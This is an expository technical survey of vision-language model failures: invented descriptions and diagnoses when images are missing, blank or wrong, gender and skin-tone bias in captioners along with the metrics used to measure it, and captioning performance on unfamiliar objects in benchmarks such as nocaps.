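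The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

The judge may have counted some harmless responses as mirages. It didn't check whether a response described anything, so a refusal to give medical advice would count as a mirage if it didn't mention the missing image. Each category has only ten questions, so one response changes a model's rate in that category by ten percentage points.

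In another experiment, closer to captioning, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, but supplied no image. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

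This experiment used only one model, and the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. It shows what Gemini 3 Pro tends to invent when told there is a picture, but not how often VLMs in general invent diseases. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake on one Phantom-0 question, reporting that a non-existent chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality. That could be just as harmful if a real X-ray had failed to upload.

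Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest where the skew comes from. If a model has no picture v for a question q, it may answer as if it had averaged over the pictures that usually come with that question:

p(a | q, no picture) = Σ_v p(a | q, v) p(v | q)

where a is the answer. Norman's captions also came from a prior alone, but here the question narrows the prior to one kind of picture. Suppose 70% of the mole photographs that accompany requests for a diagnosis in the training corpus show melanoma. A model that fitted the corpus perfectly would then give melanoma a probability of 70% when the photograph is missing. People tend to photograph and publish things that are noteworthy, so disease may well be overrepresented in such a corpus. Ahmed and colleagues assume this averaging and don't measure it, but it fits the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

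### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well models could answer existing benchmark questions without the pictures. Their *mirage score* is

accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures × 100%

On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score, the ratio of the first accuracy to the second, is about 71%. Four models had average mirage scores of 70–80% across six benchmarks, two of which used video.

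These scores include lucky guesses. With five options per question, a model that guessed at random without the pictures would get 20% right. If it got 61.5% right with them, its mirage score would be about 33%. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its score from 71% to 57%. Guessing has a larger effect on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because its questions in this test were all yes-or-no. A model that got 75% right with the pictures and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

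A model with a high mirage score may still use pictures when it has them. It might answer a question correctly from the picture when there is one, and from background knowledge when there isn't. The score mostly shows that benchmark results don't distinguish between these two ways of answering. In an extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

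To get a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. Only 240 of the MicroVQA questions were left, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on these, with pictures, was 15.4%, which is worse than random guessing. This is probably because the wording of the remaining questions suggested a wrong answer, which GPT-5.1 often still chose even with the picture. The accuracy is therefore not an estimate of how well the model interprets pictures. Asadi and colleagues recommend using it only to compare the three models used to filter the questions.

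### Why models did worse when told to guess

Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with this warning than without it on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse with the warning in 23 subjects and better in five. The warning shouldn't reduce accuracy if models answer these questions from background knowledge.

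They suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but otherwise behaves as if there were a picture, which lets it use patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't draw on when guessing. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the model's answers and didn't look inside it.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned in training which answers tend to follow which questions. A benchmark question without its picture still looks much like the training examples, so the model can use those associations. Few of those examples include a statement that the image has been removed, and adding one makes the associations less useful. By contrast, mentioning a benchmark's name raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures, which fits this explanation.

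The request for a reason may also have changed the answers. A control could add a neutral sentence of the same length and ask for a reason too. Until someone runs that control, the drop shows that the wording matters, but it doesn't establish that there are two ways of working. The drop still matters to people who build benchmarks, because many of them look for questions that don't need the picture by asking a model to guess, and this will miss some of those questions.

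### Does the question presuppose a picture?

The question "What is the license plate number shown?" implies that there is a picture with a number plate in it. A model that answers may simply be accepting what the user has told it, as when Khayatan and colleagues asked about the colour of a chair that wasn't there. The mirage rate would then measure how readily a model accepts a false assumption.

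The prompt's wording matters a great deal. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100%. They noticed fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than through the APIs, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question made them return.

Blank pictures test the objection better, because the user really has sent an image. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with an all-black image, and it answered 73.9% of them as if the image showed what the question was about. When asked where the colon was most prominent, for example, it said the upper right. A false claim that a picture exists can't explain these answers, though the questions still imply that the picture has certain contents.

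An instruction to abstain removes some of that pressure. On a separate set of questions, it reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures from 44.7% to 7.0%. But the model also declined to answer 38.0% of questions about the correct picture, up from 1.6%. The instruction made the model abstain more often in general, so it isn't clear how much better the model became at detecting blank or wrong pictures.

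The objection therefore explains part of the high rates, but it doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. People whose upload has failed will ask this kind of question, because they believe the model has their picture. And even if a question implies that there is a number plate, it gives the model no basis for the characters "BYR 3342".

### Comparing answers before deployment

The same comparison can serve as a test of a captioner before release. It needs no reference captions, only pictures from the intended use and the exact instructions that the product will send. The developer runs each request under five conditions:

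- **The correct picture.** This gives the normal answer for comparison.
- **No picture.** The model should report that it is missing. This imitates a failed upload.
- **A blank or noisy picture.** The model should report that it can't see anything useful. This imitates a covered lens or a damaged file.
- **An unrelated picture**, such as a street scene with a question about an X-ray. The model should point out the mismatch or describe the street.
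- **A wrong picture of the same kind**, such as another patient's X-ray. This is the hardest condition, because the picture looks plausible until the model compares it with the details of the request.

Answers to the same request also vary from run to run. A developer can allow for this by repeating the request a few times with the correct picture, then checking whether removing or replacing the picture changes the answer more than repetition alone does. Some details may correctly stay the same after a swap. If nine out of ten pictures in a collection show a dog, the replacement will often show one too. Details specific to one picture, such as a colour, a number or a position, are better evidence of whether the model is using the picture.

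A plain request to "describe this image" needs a slightly different test, because any real picture is a valid input. The wrong-picture conditions apply only if the picture comes with other text, such as a product title, a file name or a doctor's note, so that the developer can keep the text and swap the picture. If a shop's captioner receives the title "red leather handbag" with a photograph of a blue shoe and still describes a red handbag, it is taking its description from the title.

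*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah et al., 2026) tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples that paired questions with related pictures, unrelated pictures, or blank and noisy ones. The models' mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. The paper also introduced a detector that decides whether to release an answer, using CLIP to measure how well the question fits different parts of the picture at successive layers. The detector reduced the mirage rate to 7.5% and correctly sorted 83.5% of the samples into the three groups. It doesn't need access to the VLM's internals, so it can screen answers from commercial models. But CLIP recognises common combinations better than rare ones, so such a detector may be least reliable on unusual pictures.

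### Mirages when there is a picture

A model that invents a description when the picture is missing might also invent one when the picture is there. This would be harder to spot, because the description might happen to be correct. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this behavior in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers asked each question with and without its picture. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the one with the picture as mirage-like. If the model responded that it couldn't answer without the picture, they labelled its response with the picture as non-mirage-like. They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and looked for questions where one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one. These pairs had the same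 picture and nearly the same question, which made it harder for a classifier to rely on the topic.

Simple classifiers trained on such pairs could identify the label from activations in the main layers with up to 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 45–67%. The models' activations therefore contain some information about the label that the wording does not.

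Another version reached 97.4% by using the difference between the activations with and without the picture. The classifier may simply be detecting whether the model refused to answer without the picture, because the label depends partly on that refusal and the difference includes the activations from that run.

The labels are also only a proxy, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge. A model that bases a pneumonia finding on an X-ray will still count as mirage-like if it would have produced the same finding without the X-ray.

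They propose that mirages have two causes. In the first, *textual bias*, the model works out the answer from the question and ignores the picture. In the second, a *spurious image*, it forms an internal representation of something that isn't in the picture and answers from that. To separate the two, they measured how much a question's wording helps a model find the right answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

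The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) for Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so if the logarithm is natural, the wording typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the wording made the right answer less probable. Mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD were more common for questions with a low PHI. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that VQA-RAD mirages come mostly from spurious images, since the text helps so little.

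The evidence for two separate causes is still thin. If different kinds of question trigger different causes, training a classifier on only one kind should make the labels easier to identify. The researchers tested this by using GPT-5-mini to sort the questions by whether a person would need the picture, but it didn't help. They suggest that models and people need the picture for different questions, and they describe the two causes as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, removing predictable questions from the training data would reduce textual bias but have little effect on spurious images.

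### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to use the picture when the question already suggests the answer. On average, a model that ignores pictures has a higher loss than the best possible model by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is also known. Suppose the question is "What is the dog catching?" and the answer is "frisbee" 90% of the time and "stick" 10% of the time. If the image always determines the answer, using it removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty per question. It would remove 1 bit if both answers were equally common, so a model trained on skewed data gains less from using the image.

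Ordinary training also never pairs a question with a blank or wrong picture, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to one. The proposed method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that a question matches its own picture better than four others. The second fine-tunes the language model on four versions of each question. The model learns to answer when the picture is correct and to decline when it is blank, a wrong picture of the same kind, or a picture from another domain.

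Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models, some of them more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. On 1,000 new questions, the share of blank and wrong pictures that led to a mirage fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four runs:

| Picture | Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
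| Blank | Mirages | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| From another domain | Mirages | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Correct | Questions wrongly declined | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The mirage rates come from an automatic judge that read a caption of each picture. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training. The versions they checked still rank in the same order under the human labels as under the judge's.

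As the last row of the table shows, the model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of correct pictures across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined the most. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, cut mirages to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of correct pictures, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust this trade-off after training by making the model less likely to start a refusal. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced wrong refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

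Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B used only the second stage and varied the training examples. These are the mirage rates on a separate set of 500 questions, with the share of correct pictures declined in the last column:

| Training examples | Blank (%) | Same kind, wrong (%) | Another domain (%) | Correct pictures declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
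| Correct pictures only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| All four versions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

After fine-tuning on correct pictures alone, the model answered almost everything, so a developer who adapts a VLM with clean data may unknowingly make mirages more common. Adding blank pictures to the training data solved the problem only for blank pictures. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct pictures didn't help much, and left the overall mirage rate at 77.3%. The training data apparently has to include examples of the kind of bad input the model should decline.

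The second stage seems to account for most of the reduction in mirages. On its own, it reached an overall mirage rate of 6.1% in these experiments, while the first stage alone made mirages more common. The mathematical argument for the first stage also concerns a version of the loss that the final method doesn't use, and training with that version hardly reduced mirages.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate detector based on SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, matched TIDE's mirage rate. With either method, 6.0% of blank and wrong pictures still led to a mirage. The detector declined fewer correct pictures than the TIDE-trained model (25.8% compared with 29.2%), but the TIDE-trained model gave more right answers on correct pictures (45.4% compared with 38.4%). On most of the other models, TIDE had fewer mirages than the detector when both declined the same number of correct pictures.

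The questions in these tests mostly asked about particular details, so refusal rates may be different for free descriptions. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct pictures, the version trained only with the second stage went from declining 22.2% of them to 74.8%. Declining is right when the blur hides the answer, but people who take dim or shaky photographs could get refusals for pictures the model can describe.

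## Wrong descriptions of people

A captioner can leave out one detail and still describe the rest of the picture. If a hood and goggles hide a snowboarder's face, "person" is safe. Captioners trained on COCO often wrote "man" instead, partly because they had learned to do so from the human captions. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) notes that COCO's crowd workers named a gender even when the picture didn't show one, and gives a snowboarder as an example.

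The scene also affects the odds that a person is a woman. The COCO pictures that Burns and colleagues used had about three men for every woman, but their kitchen pictures had 0.95 women for every man. A kitchen therefore multiplies the odds of "woman" by about 2.8, which makes them roughly even. A captioner that guessed gender from the kitchen alone would be right only slightly more than half the time. The ordinary captioner in their experiments got the gender wrong in 28% of kitchen pictures and 7% of snowboard pictures. Most of the snowboarders were men, so "man" was usually right even if the captioner didn't look carefully at the person.

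### Bias amplification

Bias amplification is a stronger association in a model's output than in its training corpus. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it by first calculating a bias score:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ_g′ c(o, g′)

Here o is an activity or object, g is a gender, and c(o, g) is the number of times they occur together. If o is snowboarding and g is "man", b is the share of snowboarders who are men. The amplification for this pair is b in the model's output minus b in the training corpus. The average over a whole dataset is

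mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ_g Σ_o [b_output(o, g) − b_training(o, g)]

where |O| is the number of activities or objects. The sum includes only pairs whose training score is above 1/|G|, which is one half for two genders.

Suppose a training set has 700 pictures of male snowboarders and 300 of female snowboarders, and the test set has the same proportions. Suppose also that the captioner always identifies gender correctly when the face is visible and writes "man" when it isn't.

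| Snowboarders | "Man" | "Woman" | Share of "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training captions | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Output, face visible | 420 | 180 | 70% |
| Output, face hidden | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| All output | 820 | 180 | 82% |

The bias score rises from 0.70 to 0.82, an amplification of 0.12. The captioner is wrong about 12% of all snowboarders, but every error is about a woman, so it is wrong about 40% of the women.

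Zhao and colleagues tested two classifiers rather than captioning models. One identified activities and who was doing them in imSitu, a collection of labelled pictures, and the other labelled objects and gender in COCO. Men were 33% of the cooks in imSitu's training pictures but 16% in the model's output. The mean amplification of gender bias was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects, and it was larger for activities and objects already heavily skewed toward one gender.

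Their remedy adjusts the predictions for a whole test set together to keep the gender ratio for each activity close to the training ratio. It cut mean amplification on COCO's test pictures from 0.040 to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy. But a captioner usually receives one picture at a time. The method also assumes, as Burns and colleagues objected, that the test pictures have the same gender ratio as the training pictures, so under label shift it would push the output towards the wrong ratio.

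Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, got an even larger reduction on COCO with a simpler change. The classifier had predicted "man" for 75.6% of pictures, although only 71.2% showed men. When they moved its decision threshold to correct this, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Much of the original amplification therefore seems to come from the classifier predicting "man" too often overall, though opposite changes for individual objects can also cancel out to an average near zero.

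They also found that the 2017 metric could get the direction of a bias wrong. Men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, so the metric counts ovens as biased towards men. But men appear in about 71% of all the pictures, so ovens are associated with women. The model reduced men's share of oven pictures by another 10 percentage points, which strengthened that association, but the metric scored the change as a reduction in bias.

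To fix this, Wang and Russakovsky compare how often a pair occurs with what chance would predict, as PMI does. They also separate two directions, where A is a person's attribute, such as gender, T is an object or activity, and a hat marks a prediction:

A→T: P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A)

T→A: P(Â | T) − P(A | T)

The metric averages these differences over all pairs, reversing the sign for pairs that occur together less often than expected by chance. In the 2017 results, men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% to 83%. The model predicted a keyboard too rarely in pictures of men (0.20% against 0.32%) and a man too often in pictures with keyboards (78% against 70%). Keyboards were making the model more likely to predict "man", so the gender predictor needed correcting rather than the object detector.

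### Training a captioner to look at the person

Burns and colleagues tried to stop a captioner from using the scene in this way. They labelled a COCO picture "man" if at least one of its human captions included that word and none included "woman", and did the reverse for "woman". They then fine-tuned Vinyals and colleagues' captioner on these pictures with two additions to the usual training loss:

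- **The appearance confusion loss** uses a copy of the picture in which a flat colour covers the people. Where the human caption has a gendered word, it penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman".
- **The confident loss** uses the full picture. For a woman, it penalises p("man") / p("woman"), and for a man the inverse. Probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person" give a penalty of 0.4. Only the ratio matters, so the captioner can still give "person" a high probability.

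They called the result Equalizer and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, with repeating pictures of women until both genders were equally common, and with giving gendered words ten times the usual weight. The next table gives the percentages of captions with the right gender, the wrong gender, and no gendered word.

| Training | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
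|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Extra weight | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

Equalizer cut the error rate for women by 21 points. About half of that improvement came from correct gendered words and half from neutral ones. For men, the error rate hardly changed, and Equalizer mostly replaced correct uses of "man" with neutral words. Some of the neutral wording was probably justified. When Burns and colleagues counted a picture as gendered only if at least three of its five human captions mentioned gender, Equalizer's captions matched the human ones on gender more often than the other captioners' did.

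On a test set with 500 pictures of each gender, the error rate was 19.3% with ordinary training and 8.1% with Equalizer. Equalizer's rate was similar on the original test set (7.0%), so it was much less sensitive to this shift in the proportion of women.

A captioner can get a person's gender right from the rest of the image. To test for this, Burns and colleagues blocked out one square of the picture at a time, measured how much the probability of the gendered word fell, and checked whether the square that caused the largest drop was on a person. For "man", it was on a person 40.4% of the time with ordinary training and 51.1% with Equalizer, compared with 17.5% by chance. A second method, which used the network's gradients, showed a similar improvement. The grid was only 10 × 10, so some misses may have been close to the person, but the scene clearly still mattered. When a flat colour hid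 the people, Equalizer's captions mentioned men twice as often as women.

### Why equal numbers were not enough

Repeating the pictures of women left the error rate for women almost unchanged, at 33.8%. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because the repetition didn't balance the combinations of gender and object. For example, showing every picture of a woman three times would give the corpus equal numbers of women and men overall, but by their figures it would raise the ratio in kitchens from 0.95 women per man to about 2.8. This would remove the general preference for "man" but create a strong preference for "woman" in kitchens.

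Balancing the pictures of one activity doesn't solve the problem either. Burns and colleagues describe earlier work on a classifier whose training pictures of basketball showed Black and white people about equally often. The classifier still learned to treat a Black person as a sign of basketball, perhaps because white people were much more common in the rest of the dataset. Balancing every combination would avoid this, but there are too many combinations, as with pairs of objects.

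Wang and Russakovsky trained classifiers on photographs of faces and varied the ratio of common combinations, such as young women, to uncommon ones. Changing this ratio affected bias amplification more than random variation between training runs did. The differences between three network designs were too small to distinguish from that variation.

### Skin tone in human and model captions

Errors about women and differences by skin tone could both come from the captions, the pictures or the model. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) tried to separate these sources in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. Crowd workers labelled the apparent gender and skin tone of 28,315 people in COCO pictures. People with lighter skin were 7.5 times as common as people with darker skin, and only 226 of the 15,762 pictures were mainly of women with darker skin.

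The human captions already described people differently by race. Annotators used a racial term 18 times as often for people who appeared to be Black (0.54% of the time) as for people who appeared to be white (0.03%). Captions that described someone as white often also mentioned a person of another race. About 0.4% of the training captions contained profane language, including racial slurs.

Models trained on these captions rarely copied the racial terms. Zhao and colleagues found 14 captions with racial or cultural terms in one model's output, and for ten of those pictures no human caption had included one. These few additions were stereotyped. For example, the model wrongly described a group of people as "indians" and a street scene as having a Mexican restaurant.

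Four of the six captioners scored about 2 to 3 CIDEr points higher on pictures of people with lighter skin. SPICE scores, which compare objects, attributes and relations, did not differ noticeably. The gap therefore seems to be mostly in wording, and there is little sign that the captions left out more about people with darker skin.

The pictures also differed, because people with darker skin appeared more often outdoors. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues covered the people, matched each picture of someone with darker skin to a similar scene with someone with lighter skin, and kept the closest 40% of pairs. They then trained classifiers to guess the skin tone from the captions. In these scores, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

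| Captions | From the meaning of the sentence | From common words |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Six captioners | 52.2–56.3 | 62.8–68.0 |

People described similar scenes differently depending on the skin color of the person pictured. The automatic captions showed much less of this difference in meaning but kept the difference in word choice. For example, when one captioner wrote "road" rather than "street", the person pictured was more likely to have darker skin. Zhao and colleagues warn that newer captioners may be getting worse, but the evidence for this is weak. The matched set had only 876 pictures, and for word choice the range of uncertainty for the human captions overlaps with the ranges for five of the six captioners. The matching also ignored clothes and posture, so some differences in the captions could accurately describe differences in the pictures.

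### Masking the gendered words

Counting gendered words misses errors in the rest of the caption. In an example from Wang and Russakovsky, an ordinary captioner wrote "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water" for a picture of a woman. Equalizer corrected the gender but put her "in a bikini", and they list this caption among those with new, biased errors.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, designed a test for such details:

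1. Replace every gendered word in the captions with the same placeholder, so "a woman in a white dress" and "a man in a white dress" become identical.
2. Train a classifier to guess the person's gender from the masked captions.
3. Do the same with human captions for the same pictures, after replacing any words that the captioner never uses.
4. Compare the two classifiers.

Their metric, Leakage for Image Captioning (LIC), also takes the classifier's confidence into account:

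LIC_M = (1/N) Σ s(ŷ) × 1[f(ŷ) = a]

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

N is the number of captions, a is the person's labelled gender, f(ŷ) is the classifier's guess from the masked caption ŷ, and s(ŷ) is its confidence. The term in square brackets is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. LIC_D is the same score for the human captions. If captions contain no clues about gender, a classifier is right half the time with 50% confidence, so both scores are 0.25, or 25 on the scale Hirota and colleagues use. A positive LIC means the captioner's words reveal more about gender than people's words do.

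The idea of measuring leakage comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), which Hirota and colleagues cite as evidence that models can be biased even after training on balanced data. These are some of their results for captioners:

| Captioner | Wrong gender (%) | LIC_D (human) | LIC_M (model) | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 14.3 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Show and Tell with extra gender training | 12.9 | 39.5 | 46.7 | 7.2 |
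| The same with Equalizer's losses | 7.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 11.8 |
| Oscar | 1.4 | 39.3 | 48.5 | 9.2 |

All nine captioners in the study had a positive LIC for gender. Equalizer had the highest, even though its losses had reduced wrong gendered words from 12.9% to 7.7%. Oscar almost always got the gender right, but its other words still revealed more about gender than those in human captions did. Leakage in the human captions was already well above 25, so more than half of Equalizer's total leakage was present in the training captions. All nine also had a positive LIC for skin tone, between 4.5 and 8.6.

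Hirota and colleagues then covered the person and the object most associated with gender. Oscar's LIC_M fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still far above 25, and they conclude that the language model itself produces much of the bias. This doesn't follow, because a language model can make every caption more stereotyped but can't make captions match the actual gender of the people pictured without some information about them. That information must have come from what was still visible, such as the rest of the scene or the outline of the covered person.

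A high LIC also doesn't necessarily mean the captions are wrong. If more women than men in the pictures wear dresses, accurate captions that mention dresses will reveal gender. LIC tended to be higher for captioners with better accuracy scores, though the relationship was weak. A VLM that writes a detailed paragraph could therefore have a high LIC without making anything up. To find stereotyped errors, a developer has to check whether the details that reveal gender are in the picture.

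### Directional measures and newer models

*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) objects that LIC doesn't distinguish a captioner that writes "woman" because it sees a knife from one that writes "knife" because it sees a woman. The first captioner needs more training pictures of men with knives, while the second needs more pictures of women with other objects.

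Existing directional metrics do not detect differences in language. Nair and colleagues chose COCO captions that paired each object with equal numbers of men and women but used different verbs for them. For example, men mostly lay on beds and women mostly sat on them. LIC detected this difference, but Wang and Russakovsky's metric found no bias, and neither did *DPA* (2024), a later metric that estimates the two directions with classifiers. Both directional metrics use only gender and objects.

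Nair and colleagues' own metric, DBAC, combines the two approaches. For the direction from gender to object, it masks gendered words, trains a classifier to guess the gender and multiplies its accuracy Q by the frequency of the object word:

ω = Q × P(t) / P(a) ≈ P(t | a)

DBAC = (ω_model − ω_human) / (ω_model + ω_human)

Here t is the object word and a is the gender. For the opposite direction, the object words are masked and the object is predicted. Scaled scores range from −100 to 100, and a positive score means a stronger association than in the human captions.

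| Captioner | Gender to object | Object to gender |
|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | −43.7 | 27.4 |
| Show and Tell with Equalizer | −8.9 | 25.5 |
| BLIP | −33.9 | 10.0 |
| BakLLaVA | −63.0 | −3.0 |
| LLaVA | −76.1 | −6.8 |
| Florence | −57.9 | −10.3 |

Equalizer again reduced one direction slightly and made the other worse. Eight of the 13 captioners in the study inferred gender from objects more strongly than people did. The VLMs LLaVA and BakLLaVA, along with Florence, did so slightly less than people. These three hadn't trained on COCO, so their scores measure how they differ from COCO's human captions, not amplification.

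The negative scores in the first column may not mean that the captions were fairer, because a captioner could also get a negative score by leaving objects out. If it mentions objects half as often as people do and the classifier is equally accurate, ω halves and DBAC is −33. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation behind P(t) can distort the result, because the other words in a caption may also reveal gender.

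DBAC also isn't an error rate, so these results don't show how often LLaVA or Florence gives someone the wrong gender or adds a stereotyped detail. The measurements date from 2025, but the models are older and much weaker than the leading VLMs of 2026.

*BioPro* (2025) uses a measure closer to the choice between "man" and "person". Its tests of two LLaVA models include 3,410 COCO pictures whose annotators were unsure of the gender, perhaps because the person was facing away, and 10,780 with a clear gender. The composite bias rate is

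CBR = √[BR_n² + (BR_e − BR_e,base)²]

BR_n is the share of captions with gendered words for pictures where the person's gender is unclear, BR_e is the share for pictures where it is clear, and BR_e,base is the original model's BR_e. Suppose a model uses gendered words for 60% of unclear pictures and 90% of clear ones, and a correction lowers these to 20% and 80%. The CBR falls from 0.60 to 0.22. But the CBR doesn't measure whether the gendered word is right, so calling every woman "man" wouldn't change it.

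Examples in a prompt could also shift a VLM's prior without any training. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test for this in which the prompt contains several pictures whose captions each include at least one gendered word, followed by a new picture for the model to describe in one sentence. A developer who supplies sample captions to set the style might shift the prior unintentionally, and can check by swapping the genders in the samples.

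### Should a caption mention gender or race?

Burns and colleagues want captioners to mention gender roughly as people do. More than half of the words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered, and a captioner that avoided these words would make no gender errors but wouldn't describe people as humans do. Wang and Russakovsky question whether most applications need to predict gender. They suggest that, depending on the use, captions could use "person" instead of "man" and "woman".

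The labels are uncertain. COCO's annotators judged only appearance, which may not match a person's identity. Zhao and colleagues found that annotators in their 2021 study disagreed most often about children, people whose faces were hidden, and people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. They suggest telling annotators not to label gender or add racial terms. But they also cite research in which blind and low-vision people wanted captions to mention race in certain contexts. Leaving race out could deny them information that sighted people get from the picture.

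The right choice therefore depends on who will use the caption, but all of these positions allow "person" for a snowboarder whose face is hidden. If captions need to mention race, they should mention it for white people too, because mentioning it only for others treats white as the default.

Replacing gendered words with neutral ones also solves only part of the problem. LIC masks gendered words before passing the caption to its classifier, so changing them all to "person" would leave the score almost unchanged. Errors such as mentioning a bikini that isn't in the image would remain.

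## Pictures from other places, cameras and hospitals

The tests of gender and skin tone mostly used COCO pictures, and most of the captioners had also been trained on COCO. In use, a captioner receives pictures from elsewhere, which may show objects absent from its training captions or come from photographers, countries or hospitals not represented in its training data. Its descriptions usually get worse by an amount that depends on what has changed, but some of the measured losses come from the way the tests score answers.

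### Objects that the captions never mention

*nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark that tests captioners on hundreds of kinds of object that COCO doesn't label. Its 15,100 pictures come from Open Images, which labels 600 kinds of object. Crowd workers wrote 11 captions for each picture. Ten serve as references, and the eleventh provides a human score for comparison.

Agrawal and colleagues treated 119 kinds of object as familiar: COCO's 80, plus 39 that COCO's training captions mention more than 1,000 times, such as trees and plates. Another 394 count as new. In-domain pictures contain only familiar objects, out-of-domain pictures contain only new ones, and near-domain pictures contain both. These are the CIDEr scores on the test pictures:

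| Captions from | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, trained on COCO captions | 74.3 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| UpDown with an object detector and a pretrained language model | 76.0 | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| People | 80.6 | 84.6 | 91.6 |

The COCO-trained captioner reached 92% of the human score on familiar objects but only 33% on new ones. On COCO's own pictures, it scored higher than people, 116.2 to 85.4.

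When it made an error, it often named a familiar object that looked similar. It described a man with a shotgun as "a man in a red shirt holding a baseball bat", and a dolphin's fin as a bird. People make such errors too. In a pilot study, a worker described a red panda as "a brown rodent", so Agrawal and colleagues gave the workers a list of the objects in each picture. The human scores therefore come from people who had help that the captioner didn't have.

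The detector in the second row was trained on Open Images labels, and the captioner had to include some of the objects it detected. This requirement more than doubled the out-of-domain score without any new training captions. But it also produced the nonsensical phrase "a baseball rifle" and lowered the score on COCO images by about 20 points.

*NOC-REK* (2022) reported scores above the human ones on most parts of the nocaps benchmark, but noticeably below them on the out-of-domain test pictures. Published nocaps scores for the leading VLMs of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and they would mean something different because the benchmark's main rules forbid training on human captions other than COCO's. A VLM trained on much of the web probably has many captions about dolphins and rifles in its training data, so a high score would show that these objects are no longer new to it. To test it on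 new objects, a developer would have to choose ones that are rare in its training corpus.

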